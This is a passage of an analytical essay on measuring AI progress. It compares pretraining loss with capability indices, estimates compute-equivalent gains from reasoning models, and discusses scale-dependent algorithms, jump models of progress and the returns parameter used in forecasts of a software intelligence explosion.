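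The AECI scores of OpenAI's models show the same mismatch. In the 11 months between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points while loss barely changed. In the 19 months between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, it rose by 27 points while loss fell by 0.141. The index therefore rose somewhat more slowly per year in the period when nearly all of the fall in loss occurred. Because these figures compare only end points, they don't isolate what happened after February 2026.

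*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report by Techkoll, summarises a 5 December note in which METR researchers offered a possible explanation for the gap between perplexity and capability measures. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. Improvement in using those extra tokens can raise benchmark scores even if loss hardly changes. The ECI and MCI let models use output tokens flexibly, so they reflect both kinds of improvement, while loss reflects only better prediction.

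Suppose a capability index rises by 20 points a year from 2024 to 2026. In each of the first two years, better use of output tokens might contribute 17 points and better prediction 3. In 2026, better use of output tokens might contribute 5 points and better prediction 15. If each point from better prediction corresponded to the same fall in loss, loss would fall about five times faster in 2026, while the index would rise at the same rate as before.

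The explanation fits OpenAI's record, but it requires that gains from output tokens slowed at about the time pretraining sped up. METR presents it as a hypothesis, in a type of note that receives less review than its reports. Researchers could test it by rerunning old and new models with a fixed limit on output tokens. If the hypothesis is right, scores under the limit should show a break in 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* made a related comparison for the period when reasoning models arrived and the main indices began to rise faster. It found no acceleration in an index built from the benchmark WeirdML V2, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. This suggests that test conditions can determine whether an acceleration appears, although WeirdML restricts attempts and tools, not tokens specifically.

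Part of the mismatch may come from comparing one company's loss with an index for the whole industry, where the best score belongs to whichever company is ahead at the time. nostalgebraist finds that OpenAI's and Anthropic's capability scores each began to rise about twice as fast, more than a year apart, but that the combined frontier's rate of improvement did not double twice. A change at one company can therefore be hard to see in the combined trend, especially if that company is not in the lead.

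### Dividing the gains between compute and software

A fall in loss can come from a larger training run, better algorithms or better data, and the series does not separate them. Even the total gain in effective compute is uncertain, because it depends on the floor of the scaling law. Take the fall from GPT-4o's 0.904 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761, and suppose that the scaling exponent is 0.1. The increase in effective compute is then:

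((0.904 − E) / (0.761 − E))^(1/0.1)

| Assumed floor, E | Increase in effective compute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6-fold |
| 0.4 | 28-fold |
| 0.6 | 580-fold |

We can't tell from OpenAI's measurements which row is right. With a floor of 0.4, software would account for a factor of 2.8 if GPT-6.2 Astra's base model took ten times as much compute to train as GPT-4o's, and for the full factor of 28 if both took the same amount. OpenAI has not published the compute figures, and Raschka asked for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

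Anthropic has released slightly more. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and in many cases much less. xAI's Grok 4 had already used about five times that much in 2025. Anthropic's recent falls in loss therefore didn't require record-sized training runs, which is evidence that software contributed a large share. Kaplan similarly concludes that algorithmic progress has been fast enough to make loss a much better guide to capability than training compute. But McCandlish gave only an upper limit for most models, which isn't enough to calculate a rate of algorithmic progress. The limit also excludes compute spent on experiments.

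A capability index can't separate the effects of compute from those of software either without figures for training compute. Reasoning models also require figures for the compute used in reinforcement learning and in each answer.

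## Reasoning models as a test of the efficiency measure

OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Training a model to write out long reasoning before it answers is the largest recent change of method in AI, so it is a good test of whether compute-equivalent gains can describe such changes. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, counts reasoning training among the changes that can't really be measured as efficiency. Two researchers at Epoch AI have nevertheless estimated the gain at about tenfold, while a simple conversion of capability scores into compute gives a gain of thousands of times, or even close to a million. Most of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about how much extra compute would have improved the older models.

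### What post-training was worth before reasoning models

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues surveyed fourteen techniques that improve a model after pretraining. Typical gains were between 5 and 30 on the benchmarks where a technique helped, and fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the original training compute.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Compute per answer, compared with before |
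|---|---|---|
| Using a web browser | Over 13 on a question-answering test | 1 |
| Adding solved examples to the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tasks, about 2 on others | 5 to 50 |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on several tests | 10 |
| Training a solution checker on each step, not just the final answer | About 8 on a mathematics test | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science tests, over 67 on hard mathematics | 1 |
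| Fine-tuning to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tasks | 1 |

Reasoning models developed directly from step-by-step prompting, but that technique changes only the prompt. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, it improved Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM more than moving to the 540-billion-parameter version did. The larger model took about nine times as much compute to train, which is the source of the ninefold compute gain. But PaLM-540B had too little training data for its size, so the comparison overstates the benefit of the prompt. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models, they found smaller gains.

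Where no larger model matched the improved one, the gain was estimated by interpolation. For example, pretraining a solution checker with 200 times as much compute raised its score on a mathematics test by 20 percentage points, while training it on each step of a solution raised the score by 8 points. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, training on each step was equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

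This calculation also explains why gains differ so much between tasks. The improvement is divided by the benefit of extra compute, so the gain is very large on tasks where larger models barely improve. For example, by the straight-line method, fine-tuning PaLM on scientific text to produce Minerva gave a gain of 5 times on grade-school problems and 1,700 times on competition problems. When Minerva also generated many solutions and submitted the most common answer, the gains were 6 times and 1.2 million times.

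Davidson and colleagues consider some of these figures implausibly high. They also point out that researchers are more likely to publish a comparison with a larger model if their technique does well in it. They give no estimate for many agent programs, which let a model run code or browse the web over many steps, because a language model alone can't do the same tasks.

### A tenfold gain from the first reasoning models

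In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg applied the same idea to reasoning models in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating the benchmark scores of OpenAI's ordinary GPT models to their pretraining compute. They then found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score and divided it by the compute used for GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor.

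For the simplest curve of this kind, with p for the score and a for the steepness, the gain is:

G = ((p_new / (1 − p_new)) / (p_old / (1 − p_old)))^(1/a)

Suppose a reasoning model raises a benchmark score from 50% to 75%. The odds of a correct answer triple, from 1 to 3. If the steepness, a, is 0.5, the efficiency gain is 3^(1/a) = 3², or 9-fold. On a benchmark where compute helps half as much, a is 0.25, and the same rise in score is a gain of 3⁴, or 81-fold.

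The result for o1 was about ninefold on GPQA Diamond. Ho and Berg also used two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH level 5 and a mock version of the AIME contest, and repeated the exercise with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* expresses a tenfold gain in dollars. Instead of spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, a developer could get the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of better post-training.

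Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Ho and Berg could roughly separate the effect of the new training from the effect of longer answers. The two contributed about equally. If their effects multiply, each accounts for a gain of about 3.2 times in a tenfold total. The separation is imperfect because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older model even without extended thinking. Extended thinking multiplied its output by a further 10 to 20.

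The Claude comparison assumed that Anthropic made 3.7 Sonnet by giving 3.5 Sonnet reasoning training. Anthropic's loss figures, published over a year later, fit this assumption, since Kaplan reports the same pretraining loss for both models. However, the curve itself overstates the effect of compute by including some of the effect of better software, as does the slope that the *Rosetta Stone* study estimated from all models together. This makes the gain from reasoning look too small.

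A ninefold efficiency gain would be well short of an unlock. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, though it infers this from benchmark scores. Nine times that is 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is less than xAI used to train Grok 4.

### The capability index speeds up

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers far more benchmarks than those three. Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to the record-setting non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to the record-setting reasoning models from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. The non-reasoning line rises by 6 points a year and the reasoning line by 14. The reasoning line was already almost 5 points higher when o1-mini came out.

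So reasoning models brought both a jump and a faster trend. Epoch AI's earlier report *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the same pattern in three of its four measures, with a trend two to three times as fast. It also warned that several things had changed within a few months: developers used more reinforcement learning, models started to write reasoning tokens, and companies spent more compute on each answer.

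The estimated date of the change depends on the form of the fit. In another analysis, Epoch AI required the two lines to meet, and the best break was in April 2024, five months before o1-preview. The slope was 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 after it, and the 90% interval for the break ended in August 2024, also before the release. The early date does not rule out reasoning models as the cause, because this method would give an early date even if scores jumped in September. A fit that allows no jump has to start bending before the jump to reach the higher scores in time. If the two separate lines are extended backwards, they cross in about February 2024.

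### From index points to compute

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this 22-point difference to reinforcement learning.

The following conversion into compute is only illustrative. Suppose that the 6 points a year for non-reasoning models came from a 4.1-fold yearly increase in training compute and a threefold yearly improvement in software. Effective compute then grew 12.3-fold a year, and a tenfold increase was worth:

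6 / log₁₀(4.1 × 3) ≈ 5.5 points

At that rate, 22 points are equivalent to 10^(22/5.5), or about 10,000 times as much effective compute. If software instead improved tenfold a year, a tenfold increase in effective compute was worth only 3.7 points, and 22 points are equivalent to about 800,000 times as much.

The difference is smaller on Epoch AI's own index. As of September 2026, GPT-4o scored 128.8 to 129.4, depending on the version, and o3 scored 147.1. The gap of about 18 points equals three years of progress at the non-reasoning pace, so the efficiency gain is a factor of 12.3³, or about 1,900. With tenfold software progress, it is 41³, or about 69,000.

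These figures conflict with a gain of ten, which would have added only 5.5 points to GPT-4o's score. But the conversion cubes an assumed growth rate. If the training compute of the record-setting models had doubled each year instead of growing 4.1-fold, the 1,900 would fall to 6³, or about 220. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much compute it used for GPT-4.5, the last model in the non-reasoning series, so outsiders can't check the rate.

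The value of compute can also be estimated by comparing models that share a training recipe but differ in compute, as the *Rosetta Stone* study of benchmarks does. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart on the study's scale and 23.8 points apart on the ECI, so one unit is about 23 ECI points. At that rate, the study's average slope implies that a tenfold increase in compute adds about 8.8 ECI points. The table applies all three conversions to five pairs of models.

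| Older and newer model | Rise in ECI | Gain if software improves 3-fold a year | Gain if software improves 10-fold a year | Gain using the slope within model families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 6.6 | 16 | 59 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.5 | 23 | 100 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1, o3 | 9.5 | 53 | 360 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, o1 | 13.3 | 260 | 3,800 | 33 |
| GPT-4o, o3 | 18 | 1,900 | 69,000 | 110 |

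With the slope from model families, four of the five gains fall within Ho and Berg's range of 1 to 100, and the fifth is barely outside it. Most of the apparent conflict therefore comes from using a trend over time to estimate the effect of compute. The family slope is uncertain too, since it comes from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. The gain from GPT-4o to o3 would be about 750 with the lowest of the three slopes and about 50 with the highest.

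The choice of the older model matters about as much. Ho and Berg think that OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, which would reduce the gain from 1,900-fold to about 50-fold. OpenAI doesn't publish which base model each of its models was built on. According to AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, outsiders have to guess from a model's knowledge cutoff and price. The nearly equal losses of GPT-4o and o3 are some evidence for a common base, but two different base models can have similar losses. For the DeepSeek pair, the measured gain is probably too low rather than too high, because DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the output of an early version of R1, so the older model already had some of the benefit.

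A single number also can't describe both the jump and the faster trend. A constant gain raises every later score by the same amount and doesn't change the slope. If software improved threefold a year, the jump of almost 5 points is equivalent to about seven times as much compute, which is close to Ho and Berg's estimate. The faster trend adds another 8 points a year, which requires the gain to keep growing by a factor of about 28 a year on the same assumptions, or about 8 with the slope from model families. By the time of o3, reasoning models had been improving at the faster rate for seven months.

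### More reinforcement learning and longer answers

Some of that growth came from more compute rather than better methods. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reports that reinforcement learning improves with compute in the same way as pretraining, and that the company scaled it up for o3. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* puts the increase from o1 at about tenfold.

This barely shows up in total training compute. Ho and Berg think the reasoning models they studied took less than 20% more training compute than their non-reasoning counterparts. If reinforcement learning takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, making it ten times larger raises the total by only 9%. Developers had been putting nearly all of their compute into pretraining, and reinforcement learning gave them a second way to use it, where the first increases took little compute. Such increases can't go on for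 long. Epoch AI expected in 2025 that tenfold increases every few months would bring reinforcement learning compute up to that of the largest training runs within about a year, after which it could grow only as fast as training compute in general, about fourfold a year. Yet the ECI was still rising in a straight line in June 2026, so either the limit came later or other improvements took over.

Longer answers are another source of the gain, and training compute doesn't include the compute they use. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025) gives an extreme case. A version of o3 scored 88% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, three months after o1 had scored 32%. But it used over 1,000 times as much compute per puzzle as o1's low-compute setting, and each puzzle cost about $3,000, compared with $3 for a person. OpenAI had also fine-tuned that version of o3 on the benchmark.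 Ord estimates that the same result at an ordinary price would have taken about five years of normal progress, so the three-month interval overstates the pace.

That case may not be typical. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposite view of recent progress in general. A reader there suggested checking whether the cost of running the models doubles faster than the length of the tasks they can complete. If it does, longer tasks cost more for each hour of human work they replace.

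### Gains concentrated in mathematics and code

The three measures that sped up in Epoch AI's report consist largely of programming and mathematics. Developers have concentrated on these subjects, which suit reinforcement learning because software can check the answers. The faster trend may therefore not extend to work that is harder to check.

Ho and Berg looked for such differences by comparing the average scores of reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts on every benchmark in Epoch AI's collection. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and most of the others improved by more than five percentage points. Reasoning helped little with creative writing or with guessing where a photograph was taken. On the mock AIME, reasoning models scored far above the slow trend of non-reasoning models. The gain also varied among tests where reasoning clearly helped.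 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given its longest thinking time, gained four times as much on the mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond.

Automatic checking doesn't explain all of the differences. Reasoning models also did better on AidanBench, which asks for many original answers to open questions. There, o1 and even the small o3-mini beat GPT-4.5, a model known for good writing and probably trained with more compute. But benchmarks in general favour closed questions with checkable answers, so the share of real work that benefits could be smaller than nine-tenths.

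An index that averages over such tasks has no single conversion rate to compute. If reasoning training is equivalent to 1,000 times more compute in competition mathematics but gives no gain in creative writing, the gain for the whole index depends on how many benchmarks of each kind it includes.

### OpenAI sped up in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025

The change in the overall trend in 2024 came from OpenAI alone. OpenAI's trend accelerated roughly twofold that year, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, according to nostalgebraist. OpenAI set most of the records after its acceleration, and Anthropic has since caught up, so each company's trend has in turn looked like the trend of the whole industry.

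Epoch AI's scores support this. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and then by about 22 points a year to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may be the same speedup from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had in 2024, arriving later, rather than an effect of coding agents. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents weren't good enough at the time. If nostalgebraist is right, both accelerations came from one change of method that spread between companies, and counting them as separate discoveries would exaggerate algorithmic progress.

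The timing alone isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart of Anthropic models and found that a jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep, also fits well. dprkay expects that a larger model caused the jump and that Anthropic's use of that model in research caused some of the later speedup. A jump from a larger model would be an effect of training compute, not of reasoning.

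### Evidence that would show an unlock

GPT-4.5, a large non-reasoning model, is a partial test of whether the old method could have matched reasoning models. It was released five months after the first reasoning models and scored 137.6 on the ECI, slightly above o1-preview (135.8) and o1-mini (136.6). So a larger model with little or no reasoning training could match the first reasoning models overall, although it also benefited from five more months of software progress. This favours an efficiency gain over an unlock at that level of capability. However, GPT-4.5 scored 5 points below o1 and more than 9 below o3, and its overall score could hide particular tasks on which it made no progress.

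The most direct evidence of an unlock would be a task on which the old method stops improving as pretraining compute grows, at a score well below that of a reasoning model. Slow progress on the mock AIME isn't enough, because it may only mean that each improvement takes a lot of compute. A very large compute-equivalent gain isn't enough either. Davidson and colleagues warn that a high gain can just mean that extra compute does little for the old method, and that the figure becomes meaningless when extra compute does nothing.

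Testing this with larger pretraining runs soon becomes impossible. Matching a 1,900-fold gain over GPT-4o would take about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, over 140 times as much as Grok 4. Ho and Berg point out that there isn't enough text for an ordinary pretraining run many orders of magnitude larger than Grok 4, and that using machine-written text instead would probably change the scaling curve. Matching the largest gains with the older method would therefore require a model that nobody could train, so it is reasonable to describe those gains as the practical unlock discussed earlier.

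Repeated sampling is a test that takes fewer resources and works for tasks with checkable answers. Researchers can let the older model try each problem thousands of times and count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. In an experiment that Ord describes, the share of problems solved this way rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, over most of the range from 20% to 80%. The results OpenAI published for o1 have the same shape, so the shape alone isn't evidence that o1 does more than brute force. Ord guesses that it does, because o1 took so long to develop.

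A fair comparison gives both models the same amount of compute per problem. If they are the same size and the reasoning model writes 20 times as many tokens, the older one should get about 20 attempts. The results can be plotted as the share of problems solved against compute per problem. If reasoning shifts this curve to the left, it achieves the same results with less compute, by a constant factor. If it makes the curve steeper, that factor grows with compute. Ord considers a higher plateau a much more substantial improvement, for example if the old method levels off at 40% and the new one at 80%.

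A plateau is convincing only if the older model is sampled enough times. A problem that it solves once in 10,000 attempts will usually look impossible after 1,000. If raising the older model's attempts from 1,000 to 100,000 solved almost no more problems, while the reasoning model solved many of the remaining ones within the same budget, that would be good evidence of a practical unlock for those problems. OpenAI's ARC-AGI results can't provide this evidence, because the company never tested o1 and o3 at the same cost per puzzle.

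## Modelling and forecasting effective gains in capability

Forecasters have to represent changes like the arrival of reasoning models before anyone knows whether those changes were efficiency gains or made new capabilities possible. They can treat a new method as the equivalent of extra compute, let its value depend on the size of the training run, or add it to the trend as a jump.

| Model | Equation | Data it needs | Origin |
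|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | C_eff = S(t) × C(t) | Growth rates of software quality and training compute | Standard in the literature |
| Scale-dependent software | C_eff = S(C, t) × C(t) | Old and new methods trained at several widely separated scales | In the literature, mainly as a criticism of the simpler model |
| Trend with jumps | K(t) = K₀ + m × t + jumps | Dates and sizes of many past jumps | Illustrative |

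C is training compute and t is time. S is software quality, measured as the compute-equivalent gain over a reference method. C_eff is effective compute. K is a capability score that starts at K₀ and rises by m points a year between jumps.

### Software quality times training compute

The simplest model of growth in effective compute multiplies the growth rate of training compute by the rate of software improvement. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) guessed that software was improving 4.5-fold a year and that training compute would grow 3.5-fold a year, so effective compute would grow about 16-fold a year. The compute figure combines 2.6-fold yearly growth in spending with a 1.35-fold yearly improvement in computation per dollar. The software figure is a rough judgement based on comparing recent models.

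To turn effective compute into a capability forecast, forecasters also need its value in points:

K = k × log₁₀(C_eff) + b

Here k is the number of points that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds, and b sets the starting level. When forecasters estimate k from the same trend that they extend, the split between software and compute affects the forecast only if the growth rate of either one changes, for example if it slows down.

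Suppose a capability index rises by 14 points a year while training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, and then compute stops growing but software keeps improving at its old rate. If software improves threefold a year, effective compute had been growing 12.3-fold a year, k (the index points gained per tenfold increase in effective compute) is 12.8, and the index's growth would slow to 6.1 points a year. If software improves tenfold a year, k is 8.7 and growth would slow only to 8.7 points a year. Uncertainty about the software rate therefore matters in a compute slowdown, since the forecast growth is about 40% higher at the faster rate.

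Software progress might also slow, however. Whitfill and colleagues forecast time horizons under slower growth in compute, and they assume that algorithmic progress depends only on the compute available for experiments, so it slows too. They chose this assumption partly for simplicity. Because it rules out a self-sustaining acceleration from software alone, their forecast is not evidence against one.

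### When better algorithms need more compute

If gains depend on scale, S is a function of compute as well as time. In the earlier example of two methods with slopes of 10 and 12 points, the newer method's gain over the older one is (C/10¹⁹)^0.2, and effective compute is:

C_eff = C × (C / 10¹⁹)^0.2

A tenfold increase in training compute then raises effective compute about 16-fold, with no new invention. If compute stops growing, so does the gain.

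Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider a more extreme case in an appendix. With capability measured as effective compute, they compare the usual formula, S × C, with this one:

C_eff = min(S, C) × C

The term min(S, C) is the smaller of software quality and training compute. Better algorithms help only up to the point where training compute can exploit them. A few values in arbitrary units show the difference:

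| Software quality, S | Training compute, C | Usual formula | Extreme scale dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Between the second and third rows, software becomes ten times better but capability does not change. In the last row, ten times more compute makes capability a hundred times higher, because the larger run can use the better algorithms. With compute fixed at C, capability can never exceed C².

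Under the same formula, researchers could mistake growth in compute for progress in software. They normally calculate software quality by dividing effective compute by training compute, C. If good algorithms for larger runs already exist, effective compute is C² and the division gives C. Researchers would then report that software was improving fivefold a year whenever compute grew fivefold a year, even if nobody had invented anything.

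Cunningham and colleagues think this extreme case need not hold in future. Developers may have favoured methods that suit large runs only because they were planning such runs. If so, developers or AI systems working with fixed compute might instead look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this "directed technical change". This is plausible, but nobody has measured how much progress such a search would produce at the frontier.

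Forethought adds that scale dependence could even make rapid progress at fixed compute more likely. It imagines pools of possible algorithms that become available as training runs grow. Researchers would need more compute to reach a new pool, but could then explore it without any further increase. The pools available at 10³² FLOP might be much richer than those at 10²⁷. In that case, the past rate of progress at small scale would be a poor guide to what researchers could achieve after a large expansion of compute.

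### A trend with jumps

Neither of these models can represent a strict unlock, because no amount of compute would let the old method match the new one. An index that averages many tasks still rises by a finite amount when an unlock arrives. A simple illustrative model adds such rises to a steady trend:

K(t) = K₀ + m × t + J × N(t)

J is the size of each jump and N(t) is the number of jumps so far. If jumps arrive at random, independently of one another, at an average rate of λ a year, the score rises by an average of m + λ × J points a year.

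Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6 points a year for the best non-reasoning models and 14 for the best reasoning models. Suppose that the underlying trend is still 6 points a year and that 16-point jumps arrive every two years on average. The mean rise would be 6 + 0.5 × 16, or 14 points a year, the same as for a steady 14-point trend. These hypothetical jumps are much larger than the rise of almost 5 points that came with the first reasoning models.

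The chance of a year without a jump is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. The full set of outcomes is:

| Number of jumps | Chance in one year | Rise that year | Chance in two years | Average yearly rise over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 6 | 37% | 6 |
| 1 | 30% | 22 | 37% | 14 |
| 2 | 8% | 38 | 18% | 22 |
| 3 or more | 1% | 54 or more | 8% | 30 or more |

A two-year record is too short to tell the two processes apart. If it contains one jump, the score ends exactly where the steady trend would have put it. If it contains no jumps, which is equally likely, a forecaster would have no sign that they are possible and would conclude that progress is a steady 6 points a year. The 14-point trend for reasoning models is based on only 21 months of releases.

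Frequent and precise measurements would reveal a 16-point jump if a single model delivered all of it. But companies release models months apart, and developers usually improve a new method over several releases. A 16-point gain spread over 18 months would add almost 11 points a year to the underlying 6, which would look like a steady trend of about 17 points a year. As the record lengthens, the standard deviation of the average yearly rise falls slowly, from 11.3 points after one year to 5.7 after four and 2.8 after sixteen.

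The steady trend and the jump model have the same mean but give very different forecasts for a single year, with both long delays and early arrivals more likely under the jump model. The steady trend predicts a rise of 14 points every year. The jump model never produces a rise of exactly that size, and its median is 6. The steady trend reaches a milestone 10 points away in less than nine months, whereas the jump model gives a 61% chance that it will take more than a year. For a milestone 20 points away, the steady trend predicts 17 months, but the jump model gives a 39% chance of reaching it within the year.

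The size of jumps matters more than whether they occur. Eight one-point jumps a year would also add 8 points a year on average, but with a standard deviation of only 2.8 points. Redwood Research notes that METR's time-horizon trend stayed surprisingly smooth through the shift to reasoning models, even though the source of progress had changed. This suggests that individual advances tend to average out in broad measures. The smooth trend is weaker evidence about particular tasks, where an unlock could be large yet barely affect the overall trend.

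### The returns parameter r

These choices matter most in forecasts of what happens once AI systems do AI research themselves. A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration in which better software makes AI researchers more capable or more numerous, and they then improve the software faster, without any growth in hardware. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, discuss whether this could happen in terms of the returns to software research, usually called r:

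r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Both are logarithmic growth rates. An r of 2 means that each doubling of total past research effort doubles efficiency twice.

In the simplest model, AI does all the research, and the amount of research done each month is proportional to software efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If r is 2, the next three take about 4.2, 3.0 and 2.1 months, and progress keeps accelerating until it approaches a limit on software efficiency. If r is 0.5, the next three take 12, 24 and 48 months, and progress slows. If r is 1, every doubling takes six months, so 1 is the threshold between accelerating and slowing progress.

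Estimates of r fall on both sides of the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both grow threefold a year, which makes r equal to ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. With the tenfold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency that Anson Ho considers most likely, r would be about 2.1. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Tadepalli lists other central estimates of 0.83 from computer chess and 1.89 from language models.

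### While people still do part of the research

A value of r above 1 is not enough for an acceleration while AI does only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by two other quantities:

r × (rise in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of ln C_eff) > 1

They estimate from a regression across models that the index rises by 6.5 points for each unit of ln C_eff, or about 15 points for each tenfold increase. If r is 1, each additional point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. They compare this with a fourfold speedup reported by Anthropic's engineers, which works out to about 9% a point over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Because this is below the required 15%, they conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough, although it was getting stronger. They also think the engineers' figure is very likely too high.

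This conclusion depends on two uncertain inputs. A slope estimated from all models together, like this one, probably overstates the value of compute. The slope from individual model families, about 8.8 index points for a tenfold increase, gives higher thresholds, and a faster software rate gives lower ones:

| Value of a tenfold increase in compute | Threshold if software improves threefold a year | Threshold if software improves tenfold a year |
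|---|---|---|
| 15 points, from all models | 15% | 7% |
| 8.8 points, from model families | 26% | 12% |

The reported 9% exceeds the threshold in only one of the four cases. This is weak evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration during that period, but a plausible change in the inputs could reverse the result.

An acceleration might also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues describe a training process with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. If each part takes half of the compute and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient. After that, further progress depends on the other part.

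Tadepalli's model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of inference compute. In this model, an explosion requires returns above 1 on both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, a fixed supply of compute has to cover more and more tasks.

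Tadepalli estimates capability returns by combining the growth in METR's time horizon with the distribution of task lengths. On the central estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still have to do. The central estimates of returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both were above 1 in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of simulations, and uncertainty about its growth rate accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

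This separation differs slightly from the one between efficiency gains and unlocks. Tadepalli counts better work on a task as an efficiency gain if AI could already do the task, and assumes that length alone determines which tasks AI can do. The model therefore leaves out short tasks that require a new kind of skill.

### Measuring the gain at the same scale

If some efficiency gains came from larger training runs, past growth in efficiency overstates what research alone could achieve with fixed compute, and estimates of r are too high. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts this argument but thinks the error is probably small.

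In Davidson's hypothetical example, a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The usual calculation estimates how much compute the 2025 algorithms would have needed to match the 2026 model. The corrected calculation estimates how much they would have needed to match a model trained with the 2026 algorithms on only 10²⁵ FLOP.

| | Usual calculation | Same-scale calculation |
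|---|---|---|
| Compute used with 2026 algorithms | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| Compute needed with 2025 algorithms | 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Efficiency gain | About 3 | 2.5 |

The difference is small because compute grew only threefold between the two models. It would be much larger if the company compared a new method with one from many years earlier. Davidson guesses that reports of tenfold yearly gains at AI companies come from comparisons between recent models and asks the companies to publish the data needed for the correction.

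Even a small correction can matter when r is close to the threshold of 1. The usual calculation gives an unrounded gain of 3.3, so the correction lowers the logarithmic growth rate by about 24%. This would take an r of 1.2 below the threshold, to 0.9, but leave an r of 2.1 well above it, at 1.6.

Anson Ho, in the February 2026 guide for Epoch AI, considers scale dependence a more serious compute bottleneck. He argues that existing models attribute progress from larger training runs to research effort, so they may heavily overstate r. But many of them also assume that software improves threefold a year, a rate Ho thinks is too low, which makes r too small. He concludes that an explosion is less likely than he thought before studying the question. He does not rule it out, because automated researchers might find methods that work well at existing scales or improve training data without larger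 runs.

Davidson and Ho partly disagree because they are discussing different measurements. When a company compares its 2025 and 2026 models, both are transformers, so the comparison leaves out the transformer's growing lead over older networks. Published estimates that cover a decade can include that lead. Forethought's calculation of progress at fixed compute, which covers a period starting before transformers, roughly halves the growth rate. The same adjustment would reduce an r of 1.2 to about 0.6.

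Davidson's correction also doesn't settle whether researchers could keep finding good methods without larger experiments. The University of Chicago team argued in Epoch AI's newsletter that the need for such experiments makes an explosion harder. A same-scale comparison can't test this, because it measures only methods that researchers found while compute was growing.

### The AI Futures Project's model

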